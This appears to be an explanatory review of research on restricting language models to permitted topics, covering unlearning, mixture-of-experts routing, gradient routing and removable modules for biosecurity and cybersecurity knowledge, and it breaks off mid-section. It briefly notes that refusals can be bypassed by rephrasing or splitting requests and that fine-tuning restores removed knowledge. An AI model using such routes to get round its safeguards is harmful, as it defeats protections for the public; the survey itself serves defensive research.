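# Can limiting a language model to one topic's knowledge prevent misuse without making ordinary technical answers worse?

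## What would it mean to limit a language model to one topic's knowledge?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing that includes papers on viruses, recipes, tax guides and computer code, and the same program then answers questions on all of these subjects. Some researchers argue that when a model answers a question about one topic, it should draw only on the knowledge that the topic needs. Topic-scoped access is a general name for any arrangement under which a model can use, or will use, only the knowledge of permitted topics when it answers.

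Much of the interest comes from dual-use knowledge, which serves both legitimate and harmful ends. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives two standard examples: cybersecurity knowledge helps people patch a serious vulnerability or exploit it, and virology knowledge helps them make a vaccine or design a deadly pathogen. A developer who can only release a whole model or hold it back must either risk misuse or give up the benefits. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) call this the dual-use dilemma in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*.

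### How a model stores what it learns

A model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. A word such as "norovirus" may be split into several tokens.

A language model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine what output the model produces from a given input. Even the small models common in research on topic limits have tens of millions to several billion parameters. The parameters are arranged in layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers for every token, transforms it and passes the result on. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey with contributions from over 100 experts, describes how these lists, called representations, become more abstract from layer to layer.

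The numbers that a layer computes for a particular input are its activations. They differ with every question, while the model's parameters stay fixed once training has ended. A developer can change either. In *Enabling Precise Topic Alignment in Large Language Models Via Sparse Autoencoders*, Joshi, Cintas and Speakman (2025) change the activations. They use a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network whose units correspond to recognisable concepts, and modify those units to bring a model's output into line with a chosen topic.

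Training teaches a language model to predict the next token in a text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The next-token loss at that position is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. If *p* is 0.5, the loss is about 0.69; if *p* is 0.01, it is about 4.6. An algorithm then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. To predict virology papers well, a model has to learn a good deal of virology, so researchers use the loss on a subject's texts as a rough gauge of how much of the subject a model has learned. Anthropic acknowledges that the experiments it describes are limited because they measure next-token prediction and not performance on real tasks.

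This procedure doesn't give each subject its own part of the network. Batches of text about viruses and about soup adjust the same parameters, and changes such as better grammar or a better grasp of what heat does to proteins persist because they help with both. Knowledge of virology therefore spreads across the whole network unless the developer confines it. In a post on how to scope language models, Delcourt, Baek and colleagues note that models also distribute concepts across so many activations that no one can single one out without special tools.

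*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) observes that a model may also be able to reconstruct a removed fact from related facts. For example, a model that has lost "Anna is Ben's aunt" can infer it from "Anna is Carla's sister" and "Carla is Ben's mother". To remove the fact for good, the developer has to remove some of the related facts too, but the paper warns that removal without constraint can make a model's general usefulness collapse. This difficulty is usually called entanglement, meaning that wanted and unwanted knowledge overlap, which makes it hard to remove one without harming the other.

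How hard it is to remove one topic's knowledge from a language model depends partly on where that knowledge is stored. *Co-LMLM* (2026) describes a model that looks up facts in an external memory, so removing a fact means deleting its entry. The paper contrasts this with methods that change a model's parameters, which make the model less useful because the knowledge there is entangled. But most language models store most of what they have learned in their parameters, and how entangled that knowledge is remains an open problem. Anthropic acknowledges that some dual-use capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

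### Two claims and a counter-claim

There are two separate claims in favor of topic-scoped access. The precision claim is that answers stay precise because material from other subjects can't intrude. The safety claim is that a conversation can't move from a harmless topic to a risky related one, such as from food hygiene to growing pathogens.

People often claim both that limiting a model to one topic prevents misuse and that it makes the model's answers more precise. Suh, Jeon and colleagues (2025), writing about small models in service chatbots, want a model to deny off-topic or malicious inputs and keep to its intended function, both to prevent misuse and to uphold reliability. But by reliability they mean that the chatbot sticks to its job, which is a weaker claim than precision. A chatbot can refuse off-topic requests without becoming more accurate on its own topic.

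Supporters of the safety claim borrow ideas from computer security. Roland and colleagues appeal to the principle of least privilege, which gives a user or program only the permissions its task requires. Delcourt and colleagues add the need-to-know rule, familiar from military secrecy, and the practice of denying access unless someone has explicitly allowed it. They argue that an AI application should "stay in its lane" just as an employee's login opens only the systems the employee needs.

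A restricted model could be more precise without being safer, and vice versa. A model limited to virology for a vaccine laboratory might give excellent answers about viruses, but it would still contain some of the most hazardous knowledge there is. A model without virology might be safer but no better at anything. Evidence that a restricted model resists misuse therefore doesn't show whether it is more precise.

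A counter-claim to both is that useful answers often need connections between subjects. Bengio and colleagues write that general-purpose models are useful "precisely because they develop a broad range of knowledge and capabilities". For example, a model asked to plan a trip draws on its knowledge of geography, transport and cuisine to produce an itinerary. This example illustrates how a model works but isn't a measurement. Bengio and colleagues add in the same sentence that some types of training data are disproportionately responsible for potentially dangerous capabilities, and they consider filtering such data an effective safeguard against some of those capabilities.

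A more technical question is a better test case than a holiday. For example, someone might ask why alcohol gel works poorly against norovirus, a common cause of stomach illness, and what a restaurant kitchen can use that will not corrode steel worktops. This question involves virology, chemistry and metallurgy.

### Allowed topics and blocked topics

How much the counter-claim matters depends on whether the scope is defined by allowed topics or blocked ones. An allowed-topic design switches on only the topic in hand, while a blocked-topic design switches off only a few listed hazardous topics. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, which presents a method for making a model refuse by altering its activations, gives a sample rule of each kind. Under the blocked-topic rule, the system refuses if the input is about hate speech or adult content. Under the allowed-topic rule,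 it refuses if the input is not about legal advice.

In the trip example, a scope that allows only transport leaves the itinerary without geography or food, unless whoever set the scope foresaw that a traveller would want both. A scope that blocks virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, which are among the subjects Roland and colleagues made removable in their experiments, leaves everything the traveller needs. The counter-claim is therefore much stronger against the allowed-topic design. It applies to the blocked-topic design only when an ordinary question needs a blocked subject or something entangled with one.

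Delcourt and colleagues make a serious argument for the allowed-topic design. People don't universally agree on the full list of unacceptable uses, and a defence based on such a list covers only the threats that its makers could anticipate. A company usually has a much clearer idea of what its own application is for, so it can write down the permitted purpose and refuse the rest. This argument is persuasive for a chatbot that handles parcel deliveries, but less so for a general assistant, because whoever lists the permitted knowledge also has to anticipate every subject that a good answer might need.

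The width of a topic matters as much as the direction of the rule, and researchers define topics very differently. Delcourt and colleagues permitted all of science, technology, engineering and mathematics. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) mostly restricted models to types of task, such as judging whether a film review is positive. Permitting all of science preserves many connections, but it also lets in much of the physics, chemistry and computing that the restriction is meant to keep out. A domain as narrow as film reviews keeps out those hazards, but tasks within it have little use for the connections.

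In practice, limiting a model to one topic's knowledge means keeping that topic plus a large base of language and general facts. Yunis and colleagues note that applications with a specific purpose still require general language understanding, and Roland and colleagues switch modules on and off beside a general-purpose core that is always active. A good part of the dispute is over how large the general base should be.

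To test a scope, researchers turn it into a forget set of material on which the restricted model should do badly and a retain set on which it should still do well. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) formally defines the standard version, in which both are sets of token sequences and the aim is to change the model's original parameters so that it forgets the targeted information but behaves as before on the retain set. The sets can also depend on the customer. In Roland and colleagues' scheme, virology belongs to the retain set for a deployment with a legitimate need for it and to the forget set for the others.

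The forget and retain sets can include questions on the same subject. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026), one forget topic is the disaster that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, and a matching retain question is about the year of the shuttle's first flight. Collateral damage is most likely to show up on closely related questions like this one. If the retain set covered only film trivia and capital cities, a model could score well on it even after losing all its knowledge of the space programme.

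The two designs also differ in their mathematics. Unlearning, which means changing a finished model's weights (parameters) to make it worse on a chosen subject, commonly combines two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for all the parameters, and λ sets how much weight forgetting gets. The retain part is the average of −log *p* over the retain set, so lowering it makes that text more probable. In the most basic method, the forget part is the average of log *p*, without the minus sign, over the forget set, so lowering it makes that text less probable. This is a blocked-topic design, since someone must supply the texts to forget. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) replaces the forget set with text that the model generates. Whatever the model tends to write becomes less probable, except where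 the retain set protects it, which makes this an allowed-topic design. *Exclusive Unlearning* acknowledges that the method removes knowledge whether or not it is harmful, and so suits applications whose makers can say exactly what to keep.

### Absent knowledge and withheld knowledge

A model that *can* use only permitted knowledge lacks the rest. A model that *will* use only permitted knowledge still has the rest and withholds it. Users who ask polite questions may never notice the difference, but an attacker will. A developer can set a scope in four places:

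- In the training data, the developer removes text on a subject before training (data filtering), so that the model never learns from it.
- In the parameters, the developer confines a subject to a part of the network that can later be switched off, or applies unlearning to a finished model.
- In the trained behaviour, further training teaches the model to decline requests outside its scope, as when Yunis and colleagues trained models to reply to such requests that they could not answer.
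- In filters around the model, separate software checks what goes in or comes out, as in the topic-control tool from NVIDIA, whose documentation shows sample rules for a customer service agent that responds only to relevant queries.

Roland and colleagues describe refusals and filters as behavioural layers on top of knowledge the model still has. These layers can fail. According to Bengio and colleagues, users can sometimes obtain harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Data filtering aims to keep the model from learning that knowledge, which leaves much less for a prompt to extract. This approach is less flexible, because a developer who wants to serve one group of customers with virology and another without it has to train two models, and every further combination adds to the cost.

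Methods that act on the parameters are harder to classify, since a model may do badly on a subject either because the knowledge is gone or because something suppresses it. Researchers distinguish the two by trying to bring the knowledge back. Roland and colleagues fine-tune the restricted model (train it a little further) on 512 text sequences from the forbidden subject, about half a million tokens, and then measure its loss on that subject again. If this small amount of training restores performance, the knowledge was still in the model. They use this amount to represent an attacker with limited means, and expect that with far more data or computing power even a model trained on filtered data would partly recover.

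Absence is therefore a matter of degree. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that filtering was effective and selective in models that anyone can download and modify, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. These models work on proteins and learn mainly from biological data, so the result does not carry over directly to language models. It does mean that a claim that a model lacks some piece of knowledge should include a figure for how much retraining the model withstood before the knowledge came back.

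## Do language models already keep topics apart internally?

The most literal form of topic-scoped access is to run only the part of a model relevant to a question, such as the virology part for a question about viruses. This only works if the model has such parts, and ordinary training isn't designed to create them. The common mixture-of-experts architecture is the obvious place to look for them because it runs only some of a model's parameters at a time.

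In each layer of a typical language model, an attention step carries information between tokens, and then a feed-forward network transforms each token's representation separately. In a dense model, every token passes through the whole feed-forward network. A mixture of experts replaces that network with many smaller ones, called experts, and a learned router selects a few of them for each token. Developers use this design mainly because it takes less computation to run, and *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) calls it the dominant choice for scaling language models.

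### How the router selects experts

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) set out the standard procedure in *RouterInterp*. The router multiplies the token's representation *x* by a matrix of learned numbers, which gives a score *h* for each of the *N* experts. A softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The layer keeps the *k* experts with the largest weights, runs only those, and adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its weight:

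$$g_i(x)=\frac{e^{h_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{h_j(x)}},\qquad y=\sum_{i\in\mathcal{T}}g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

Here $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert *i*, and $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of *k* selected experts.

Suppose a layer has four experts with scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, and *k* is 2. The weights are about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. Experts 1 and 2 have the largest weights, so only they run. If expert 1 outputs (2, 0) and expert 2 outputs (1, 1), the layer outputs 0.64 × (2, 0) + 0.24 × (1, 1), or (1.52, 0.24). Many models also rescale the selected weights to add up to 1, which here gives 0.73 and 0.27.

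The router repeats this selection for every token in every layer, so parts of the word "norovirus" may pass through different experts, and no single expert receives the whole question. All subjects share the same attention steps.

The procedure does not explicitly use topics, and one common addition may even discourage the router from separating them. Without correction, routers tend to send nearly everything to a few experts, so developers add a load-balancing loss, which penalises uneven use. Lasy and colleagues point out that a small training batch covers only a few subjects, so the router has to scatter each subject across the experts to use them all evenly. This argument depends on the batches being small. OLMoE, an open model that appears in several of these studies, was trained on batches of four million tokens, which can cover many subjects, so load balancing probably explains less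 of any scattering in that model.

### What experts specialise in

Early evidence mostly suggested that language models do not keep topics apart internally. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) compared routing on several kinds of text and found no obvious pattern by topic. Scientific papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers went to almost the same mix of experts at every layer, and only a set of mathematics problems differed slightly. But indentation in code always went to the same experts. Herbst and colleagues also cite OpenMoE, by Xue and colleagues (2024), as evidence that routing mainly follows individual tokens and syntax.

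*Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices* (2024) tested a router that assigns whole sequences to experts, which should make experts more likely to specialise by topic. Even so, questions about global facts and questions about management had similar routing patterns.

Later studies looked at larger pools of experts. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) grouped the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, into nine domains such as mathematics, biomedicine and law. For each domain, they listed the experts that received the most routing weight in each of three open models. They measured the overlap between two domains as the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on either, so two domains that share seven of their eight top experts score 7/9, or 0.78. The average overlap was about 0.87 in all three models.

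Routing was therefore highly concentrated, but mostly in the same experts whatever the subject. In each layer, a group of two to five experts took up to 70.5% of the routing weight. When Wang and colleagues suppressed this group in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, accuracy fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%, depending on the layer. They acknowledge that they did not systematically compare this with suppressing other experts, so some of the drop could come from disturbing any heavily used part of the layer. By default, they also recorded routing at the last token of each question. In a multiple-choice exam, that token may be the same piece of formatting every time, which would inflate the overlap between subjects.

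Wang and colleagues found that specialist vocabulary was also spread out, with chemical symbols, biomedical identifiers and financial jargon going to many less-used experts depending on context. A developer who wanted to switch off chemistry would therefore have no short list of experts to remove.

Herbst and colleagues argue that experts specialise in narrow tasks. They collected the texts to which each expert contributed most strongly and had a language model write a one-sentence description of the expert's role. For most of the hundreds of experts they examined, the description could pick out further texts that activated the expert. One expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and another completes the rules of role-playing games. A few come close to specialising in a topic, including one that works mostly on patents and legal documents.

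To check these descriptions numerically, Herbst and colleagues grouped the vocabulary into as few as 10 broad clusters and as many as 5,000 narrow ones, and measured how far each expert departed from its layer's average. In late layers the departure was much larger for the narrow clusters, which the researchers take as evidence against broad topic experts. The individual examples are more persuasive, because part of this gap is arithmetic: merging narrow clusters into broad ones can shrink this kind of divergence but never increase it.

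Lasy and colleagues found that experts are more coherent than chance but far from covering a single topic. For each expert, they used sparse autoencoders, whose units they call features, to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would select that expert. They then sorted the features into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert's 20 features would all fall into one group if it covered a single topic, and into about 16.6 groups if they were a random collection. The average was 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE.

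The two findings can both be true. An expert may have one task to which it contributes most strongly, which is what Herbst and colleagues looked for, along with a dozen weaker uses that still affect routing. The weaker uses matter for switching topics off because removing the expert removes all of them.

Lasy and colleagues also explain why unrelated subjects might share an expert. Two subjects that rarely occur in the same text interfere little with each other, because the expert seldom has to process both at once. If this is right, removing an expert to block virology could damage answers on an unrelated subject that nobody would think to test.

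Some studies do find specialised experts. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compared Hebrew and English text and found that about a quarter of the experts in one model, and 56.2% in another, were more active on one language than the other. But languages differ in almost every word, whereas a virology paper and a recipe in English share most of their grammar and much of their vocabulary. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) reports that models trained on images and text develop experts specialised by domain and visual concept, and uses these experts to adapt a model to a new domain efficiently. Switching a domain off without other losses is much more demanding, because it requires experts that are active nowhere else, while adaptation only requires experts that are unusually active in the domain.

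### Neurons that serve several topics

Dense models have the same problem on a smaller scale. A neuron is one of the numbers that a feed-forward network computes, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share neurons.

Herbst and colleagues measured this sharing in 12 models with 58 concepts. For each concept, they trained simple classifiers to detect it from one neuron, then from more, up to 64. One neuron was often not enough in dense models, but in mixture-of-experts models it often worked almost as well as many, especially when the model runs a small fraction of its experts. Such models seem to separate concepts better. But the concepts were mostly things like parts of speech and features of code, and a model with a neuron dedicated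 to one concept may still not have an expert dedicated to one topic.

### Making experts narrower by design

The experts in a mixture-of-experts model can match tasks if the developer trains for it. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) compared three training objectives. Ordinary training and load balancing both spread each task across many experts. Adding a loss that rewards task-specific routing sent each task mostly to one expert, with comparable accuracy. Roland and colleagues go further and use no learned router, since the label on each training text determines which module it trains.

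Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, tried to get the same effect by using so many experts that each could handle a single concept. Each layer of their model has 262,144 experts. Storing that many separate networks would take far too much memory, so the model builds each expert by pairing one of 512 first halves with one of 512 second halves, which gives 512 × 512 combinations. An extra loss trains the router to assign each token to a specific expert with high confidence.

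Some of the resulting experts are very narrow. One responds to chemical formulas such as SO₂ and CCl₄. It also responds to "Formula F1" and "Formula F2", which seem to name mixtures rather than compounds, so even this expert may be responding partly to text that looks like a formula.

Park and colleagues report switching off knowledge by academic domain without degrading general performance. This is the closest existing test of the literal proposal, since no one specified in advance which topics to separate. Two things limit its support for the proposal. First, the models were small and had little performance to lose. The best 4.1-billion-parameter version scored 38.0% on MMLU, where guessing yields 25%. Second, each expert is a pair of halves, and each half is shared by 512 experts. A developer can block a particular pair while the model runs, but can't delete its parameters without damaging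 hundreds of other experts. Someone with the model's weights could presumably undo the block.

The design itself lowered general performance slightly. Averaged over eight general benchmarks, the same version scored 51.1%, compared with 52.0% for a dense model of similar size that Park and colleagues trained on the same amount of text.

### Moving hazardous knowledge into removable experts

In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) start from a finished mixture-of-experts model, accept that its knowledge of different topics is mixed together, and try to move one hazardous subject into new experts that they can then delete. They applied this blocked-topic design to three open models, Qwen3.5, Intern-S2 and Gemma 4, separately for biosecurity and for cybersecurity. These models have 128 or 256 selectable experts per layer, of which eight run for each token.

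The method, called REX, adds eight new experts to each layer. To choose their starting parameters, Jin and colleagues measure how often the router selects each original expert on hazardous text and subtract how often it does so on general text. An expert that the router selects for 9% of hazardous tokens and 1% of general ones is a better candidate for copying than one it selects for 30% and 28%, because the first is more specific to the hazardous subject. The researchers copy the eight experts with the largest differences and weaken the originals by scaling down their parameters.

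Further training then separates the two kinds of knowledge:

- **Frozen parameters.** The attention steps, token embeddings, normalisation, output layer and any always-active shared experts do not change. Only the selectable experts and the routers learn.
- **Gradient mask.** A gradient specifies how training should adjust each parameter. Gradients from hazardous text change only the new experts, and gradients from general text change only the original ones. The routers learn from both.
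- **Router mask.** On general text, the method sets the new experts' scores to minus infinity before selection, which gives them a weight of zero. In the four-expert example, masking expert 1 would leave experts 2 and 3 to run. The original experts therefore have to learn to do without the new ones.

The router mask applies only during training, so two extra losses train the routers to send hazardous tokens to the new experts and keep general tokens away from them. Without training to maintain it, the hazardous knowledge in the original experts gradually fades. Finally, Jin and colleagues delete the new experts and apply a light round of unlearning to the remaining model, which scrambles its internal representations of hazardous text.

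They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test on which guessing yields 25%. The biology scores, in percent, show what each step contributed:

| Version of the model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| New experts deleted | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| Unlearning only, on the original | 41.6 | 33.3 | 48.5 |
| New experts deleted, then unlearning | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
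| Unlearning only, then fine-tuning | 78.8 | 81.0 | 71.5 |
| Deletion and unlearning, then fine-tuning | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| Unlearning, fine-tuning with the new experts attached, then deletion | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |

Deleting the new experts removes something specific to them. When Jin and colleagues instead deleted the same number of randomly chosen original experts from Intern-S2, the biology score barely changed. But deleting the new experts alone left between 65% and 84% of the original models' above-chance score, so much of the knowledge remained in the rest of the network. Most of the immediate drop in score came from the unlearning step.

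The benefit of moving the knowledge is clearer after fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues trained each version on 250 million tokens of general instructions, with the life-science material removed. Fine-tuning restored nearly all the biology that unlearning alone had suppressed, but much less came back when they kept the new experts attached during fine-tuning and deleted them afterwards. They explain that the router sends biology-related tokens to the new experts, so deleting those experts also removes most of what the model relearns about the subject.

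This protection depends on having the new experts during fine-tuning, but only the developer has them, so anyone else who downloads the public model must fine-tune without them. In the closest test Jin and colleagues ran, Qwen3.5's biology score rose from 32.4% to 63.0% after fine-tuning on text unrelated to biology. Training it on virology papers would presumably recover more biology knowledge.

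The measured loss of general ability depends on which model is the baseline. Jin and colleagues emphasise that deleting the new experts lowered Qwen3.5's MMLU score by less than 3 points, but both versions in that comparison had already gone through the earlier steps. Compared with the original model, the biology version of Qwen3.5 lost 5.2 points, falling from 82.4% to 77.2%, and the cybersecurity version lost 1.7. In Gemma 4, removing cybersecurity knowledge unexpectedly lowered the score on school mathematics problems from 71.4% to 53.6%. When fine-tuning came before deletion, the score was 69.9%.

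Most of the MMLU loss in the biology versions was in neighbouring subjects. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of the exam but accounted for 57% to 75% of the decrease. On Intern-S2, the model with unlearning alone scored 85.8% on these ten subjects, while the model that had also lost the new experts scored 68.2%. The two differed by about a point on all other subjects. Someone asking how to clean a kitchen after a norovirus outbreak needs the kind of ordinary health knowledge that was removed along with the hazardous material.

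## Can a model be trained so that a topic can be switched off?

Jin and colleagues had to separate biology from everything else after training had mixed them. A developer who controls training from the start can try to prevent the mixing. The usual plan is to reserve a group of parameters, called a module, for each sensitive topic and to train the model so that text on that topic mainly changes that module. Setting the module's parameters to zero after training, which researchers call ablation, should then remove the model's knowledge of the topic and little else.

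The hard part is deciding how much the module should share with the rest of the network. Virology papers teach a model English, statistics and chemistry as well as virology. A module that shares nothing has to learn the English, statistics and chemistry again from virology papers alone. But if training on the papers can change the whole network, no one can delete the virology cleanly.

### One expert per domain

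DEMix (Gururangan and colleagues, 2021) allows little sharing between domains. It replaces the feed-forward network in each layer with one expert per domain, and a text's domain label, rather than a learned router, determines which expert runs. Text from every domain still trains the attention steps. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues note in *Gradient Routing* (2024) that disabling a domain's expert gave Gururangan and colleagues roughly the model they would have had without training on that domain.

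The experts in DEMix are all the same size and share no feed-forward network, so an expert for a rare subject has to learn the basics of language from very little text. Roland and colleagues tested DEMix on children's stories with a few rare topics, and it did far worse than every other method they tried, even on ordinary stories. The problem should be smaller for domains with plenty of text, but hazardous subjects are usually a small part of the training data.

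In *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tied experts to access rights. They were concerned with confidential documents, not hazardous ones. For example, a company might want to train a coding assistant on all of its code repositories, even though each engineer may read only some of them. They start from a model trained on public text and train a small add-on network, or expert, for each repository or group of documents, leaving the original parameters unchanged. When a user asks something, the system picks the most relevant experts among those the user may access and combines them.

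The design aims at a strict guarantee called non-interference. Let *a* be the set of domains a user may access, and let *D* and *D′* be two training collections that are identical on those domains but may differ in any way on the others. The model satisfies non-interference if, for every input *x*,

$$M_D(a,x)=M_{D'}(a,x)$$

where *M* gives the probability of every possible output. In other words, no change to the forbidden documents can change the answer. The choice of experts has to meet this condition too, since a router trained on all the documents could reveal something about the forbidden ones. In one version, the system turns the opening of the user's text into a list of numbers and compares it with similar lists for the permitted domains only.

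Tiwari and colleagues tested this on 50 Reddit communities and 79 code repositories, measuring accuracy by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average loss. They report that their system improved perplexity by 38% on the Reddit text and by 44% to 62% on code compared with a model trained only on public data, and added at most 1.9% to the response time. They also found that users with access to several domains got significantly better output when the system used several experts at once instead of one. This partly supports the view that good output draws on several subjects, although combining neighbouring Reddit communities is very different from combining virology and metallurgy.

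The guarantee is exact, but it covers only documents someone has assigned to a domain. The public base model is always active, so no access policy can remove virology it learned from public text. The design therefore suits company secrets, which appear in few places, better than hazardous science, which is widely discussed in public text.

### Controlling what each text can change

Cloud and colleagues propose gradient routing, which uses the whole network for every prediction but restricts how the network learns from each text. Training on a text involves two passes through the network. In the forward pass, the model predicts each token, and its errors determine the loss. In the backward pass, an algorithm works back from the loss through the layers to compute the gradient for each parameter. Gradient routing leaves the forward pass unchanged and multiplies parts of the backward pass by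 weights that depend on the text.

Suppose *v* is a number computed somewhere in the network, and *u* stands for each number computed directly from it. The altered gradient of the loss *L* at *v*, marked with a tilde, is

$$\frac{\tilde{\partial} L}{\tilde{\partial} v}=\sum_{u}\alpha_{(v,u)}\,\frac{\tilde{\partial} L}{\tilde{\partial} u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

The developer chooses the weights α for each kind of text. If they are all 1, this is ordinary training. A weight of 0 blocks one path, so training on that text doesn't change parameters that affect the loss only through that path.

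Cloud and colleagues remove a topic by adding neurons to some layers, training the model from scratch so that text on the topic mostly updates the added neurons, and then deleting those neurons. A very short round of training on permitted text repairs some of the damage from the deletion. They tried this on a model with 28 million parameters trained on children's stories. The text to be forgotten was every story that mentioned trees, forests or woodlands, about 20% of the total.

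When every forget story had a label, data filtering was the most robust method against retraining. But when some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more than filtering. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to an effect they call absorption. Training on labelled stories builds features for trees and forests in the reserved neurons. Those neurons then help to predict unlabelled forest stories too, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from. In a separate demonstration, they routed only the token "California" to a single position in the model's representations, and that position also became associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

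DEMix did not benefit from absorption, because its general expert alone processes the unlabelled stories and learns whatever is in them. When any forest stories were unlabelled, deleting the forget expert improved the model's predictions of forest stories instead of worsening them.

Gradient routing made models worse on permitted text, and the damage grew as Cloud and colleagues routed more text. In a larger test, on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, they routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology texts and by 1.94 on general educational web pages. They then trained the model for 32 steps on general text, followed by two of the biology texts, to see how much of the lost ability would return. Afterward, the loss was still 0.18 higher on biology and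 0.03 higher on general text. The lasting effect was therefore greater on biology, but the difference was small, and training on two texts is a weak attack.

### Removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, present a refinement called selective gradient masking (SGTM). The original version of gradient routing blocks the learning signal partway through the network, which also distorts what the earlier layers learn. SGTM computes all gradients normally and then discards the ones it doesn't want. It reserves some neurons and attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention step) for the hazardous subject and treats three kinds of text differently:

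| Text | Forward pass | Backward pass | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled hazardous | Whole network runs | Gradients for general parameters set to zero | Reserved only |
| Labelled general | Reserved parameters set to zero | Normal | General only |
| Unlabelled | Whole network runs | Normal | Both |

The general parameters work alone during training on labelled general text, which prepares the model for ablation. For unlabelled text, the method relies on absorption.

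Shilov and colleagues first measured how well absorption works on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the subject to remove. They left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After ablation, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the general parameters. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. Unlabelled Spanish changed the reserved parameters much more than unlabelled English did. In the general parameters, the two languages caused changes of similar size, so the size of the changes can't fully explain why so little Spanish remained.

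They then trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and removed biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons for biology. They labeled articles with Wikipedia's own classifier, so some biology remained in articles on other subjects. For comparison, they trained models on filtered data. A weak filter removed only biology articles, while a strict one also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment.

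Shilov and colleagues express the results as a compute penalty, the share of training compute that an unrestricted model could have skipped and still matched the restricted model's loss. A penalty of 38% means that the restricted model predicts text on a subject only as well as the unrestricted model does after 62% of its training compute.

| Test articles | SGTM | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
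| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| Culture, geography and history | 5% | −10% | −15% |

The filtered models improved on general subjects because they used the same amount of computation to train on more text about them. For SGTM, Shilov and colleagues give the general penalty as 5% in some places and 6% in others, both small compared with the 38% penalty on neighbouring subjects. The weak filter removed no medicine or chemistry articles, yet the penalty on those subjects was still 7%. Some biology articles evidently help a model to understand medicine and chemistry, so part of the loss would occur with any method. SGTM's loss is larger, presumably because its reserved neurons hold some knowledge of the neighbouring subjects as well as biology.

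Shilov and colleagues argue that SGTM offers the best trade-off, since at any given loss on neighbouring subjects its loss on biology was higher than with either filter. In the final models, however, SGTM removed only four points more biology than the weak filter and lost 31 points more on medicine, chemistry and environment. They respond that the experiment makes filtering look too good, because much larger models learn efficiently from few examples, so the biology a filter misses could matter more in them.

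Shilov and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on a mixture that was half biology until it predicted biology as well as the unrestricted model. This took 350 steps for the SGTM and strictly filtered models, 325 for the weakly filtered model and 50 for a model that had undergone unlearning. SGTM's resistance to relearning could be partly because the model was slightly worse overall. When they compared it with filtered models that were equally good on general text, it resisted relearning biology no better than the weakly filtered one, and it relearned faster in the early steps.

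A topic that can be switched off should also be useful when it is on. The standard version of SGTM already had a penalty of 85% on biology before ablation, so a vetted laboratory would have received a model that was poor at biology. A looser version, which let biology text change more of the shared parameters, had a penalty of 30% before ablation and 88% afterwards.

### A general core with removable modules

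Roland and colleagues designed gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM, to make several topics removable while keeping each of them useful. They keep a full-sized feed-forward network in every layer, called the core, and add one much smaller network for each sensitive topic. The output of the layer is

$$h_{\text{out}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

Here $h_{\text{in}}$ is the representation that enters the layer, $E_1$ is the core and $E_2$ to $E_N$ are the topic modules. Each $m_i$ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off, and $m_1$ is always 1. If the topic modules cover virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code, in that order, a vaccine laboratory would get *m* = (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and the general public would get (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). Labels determine which modules are on during training, and whoever deploys the model chooses afterwards.

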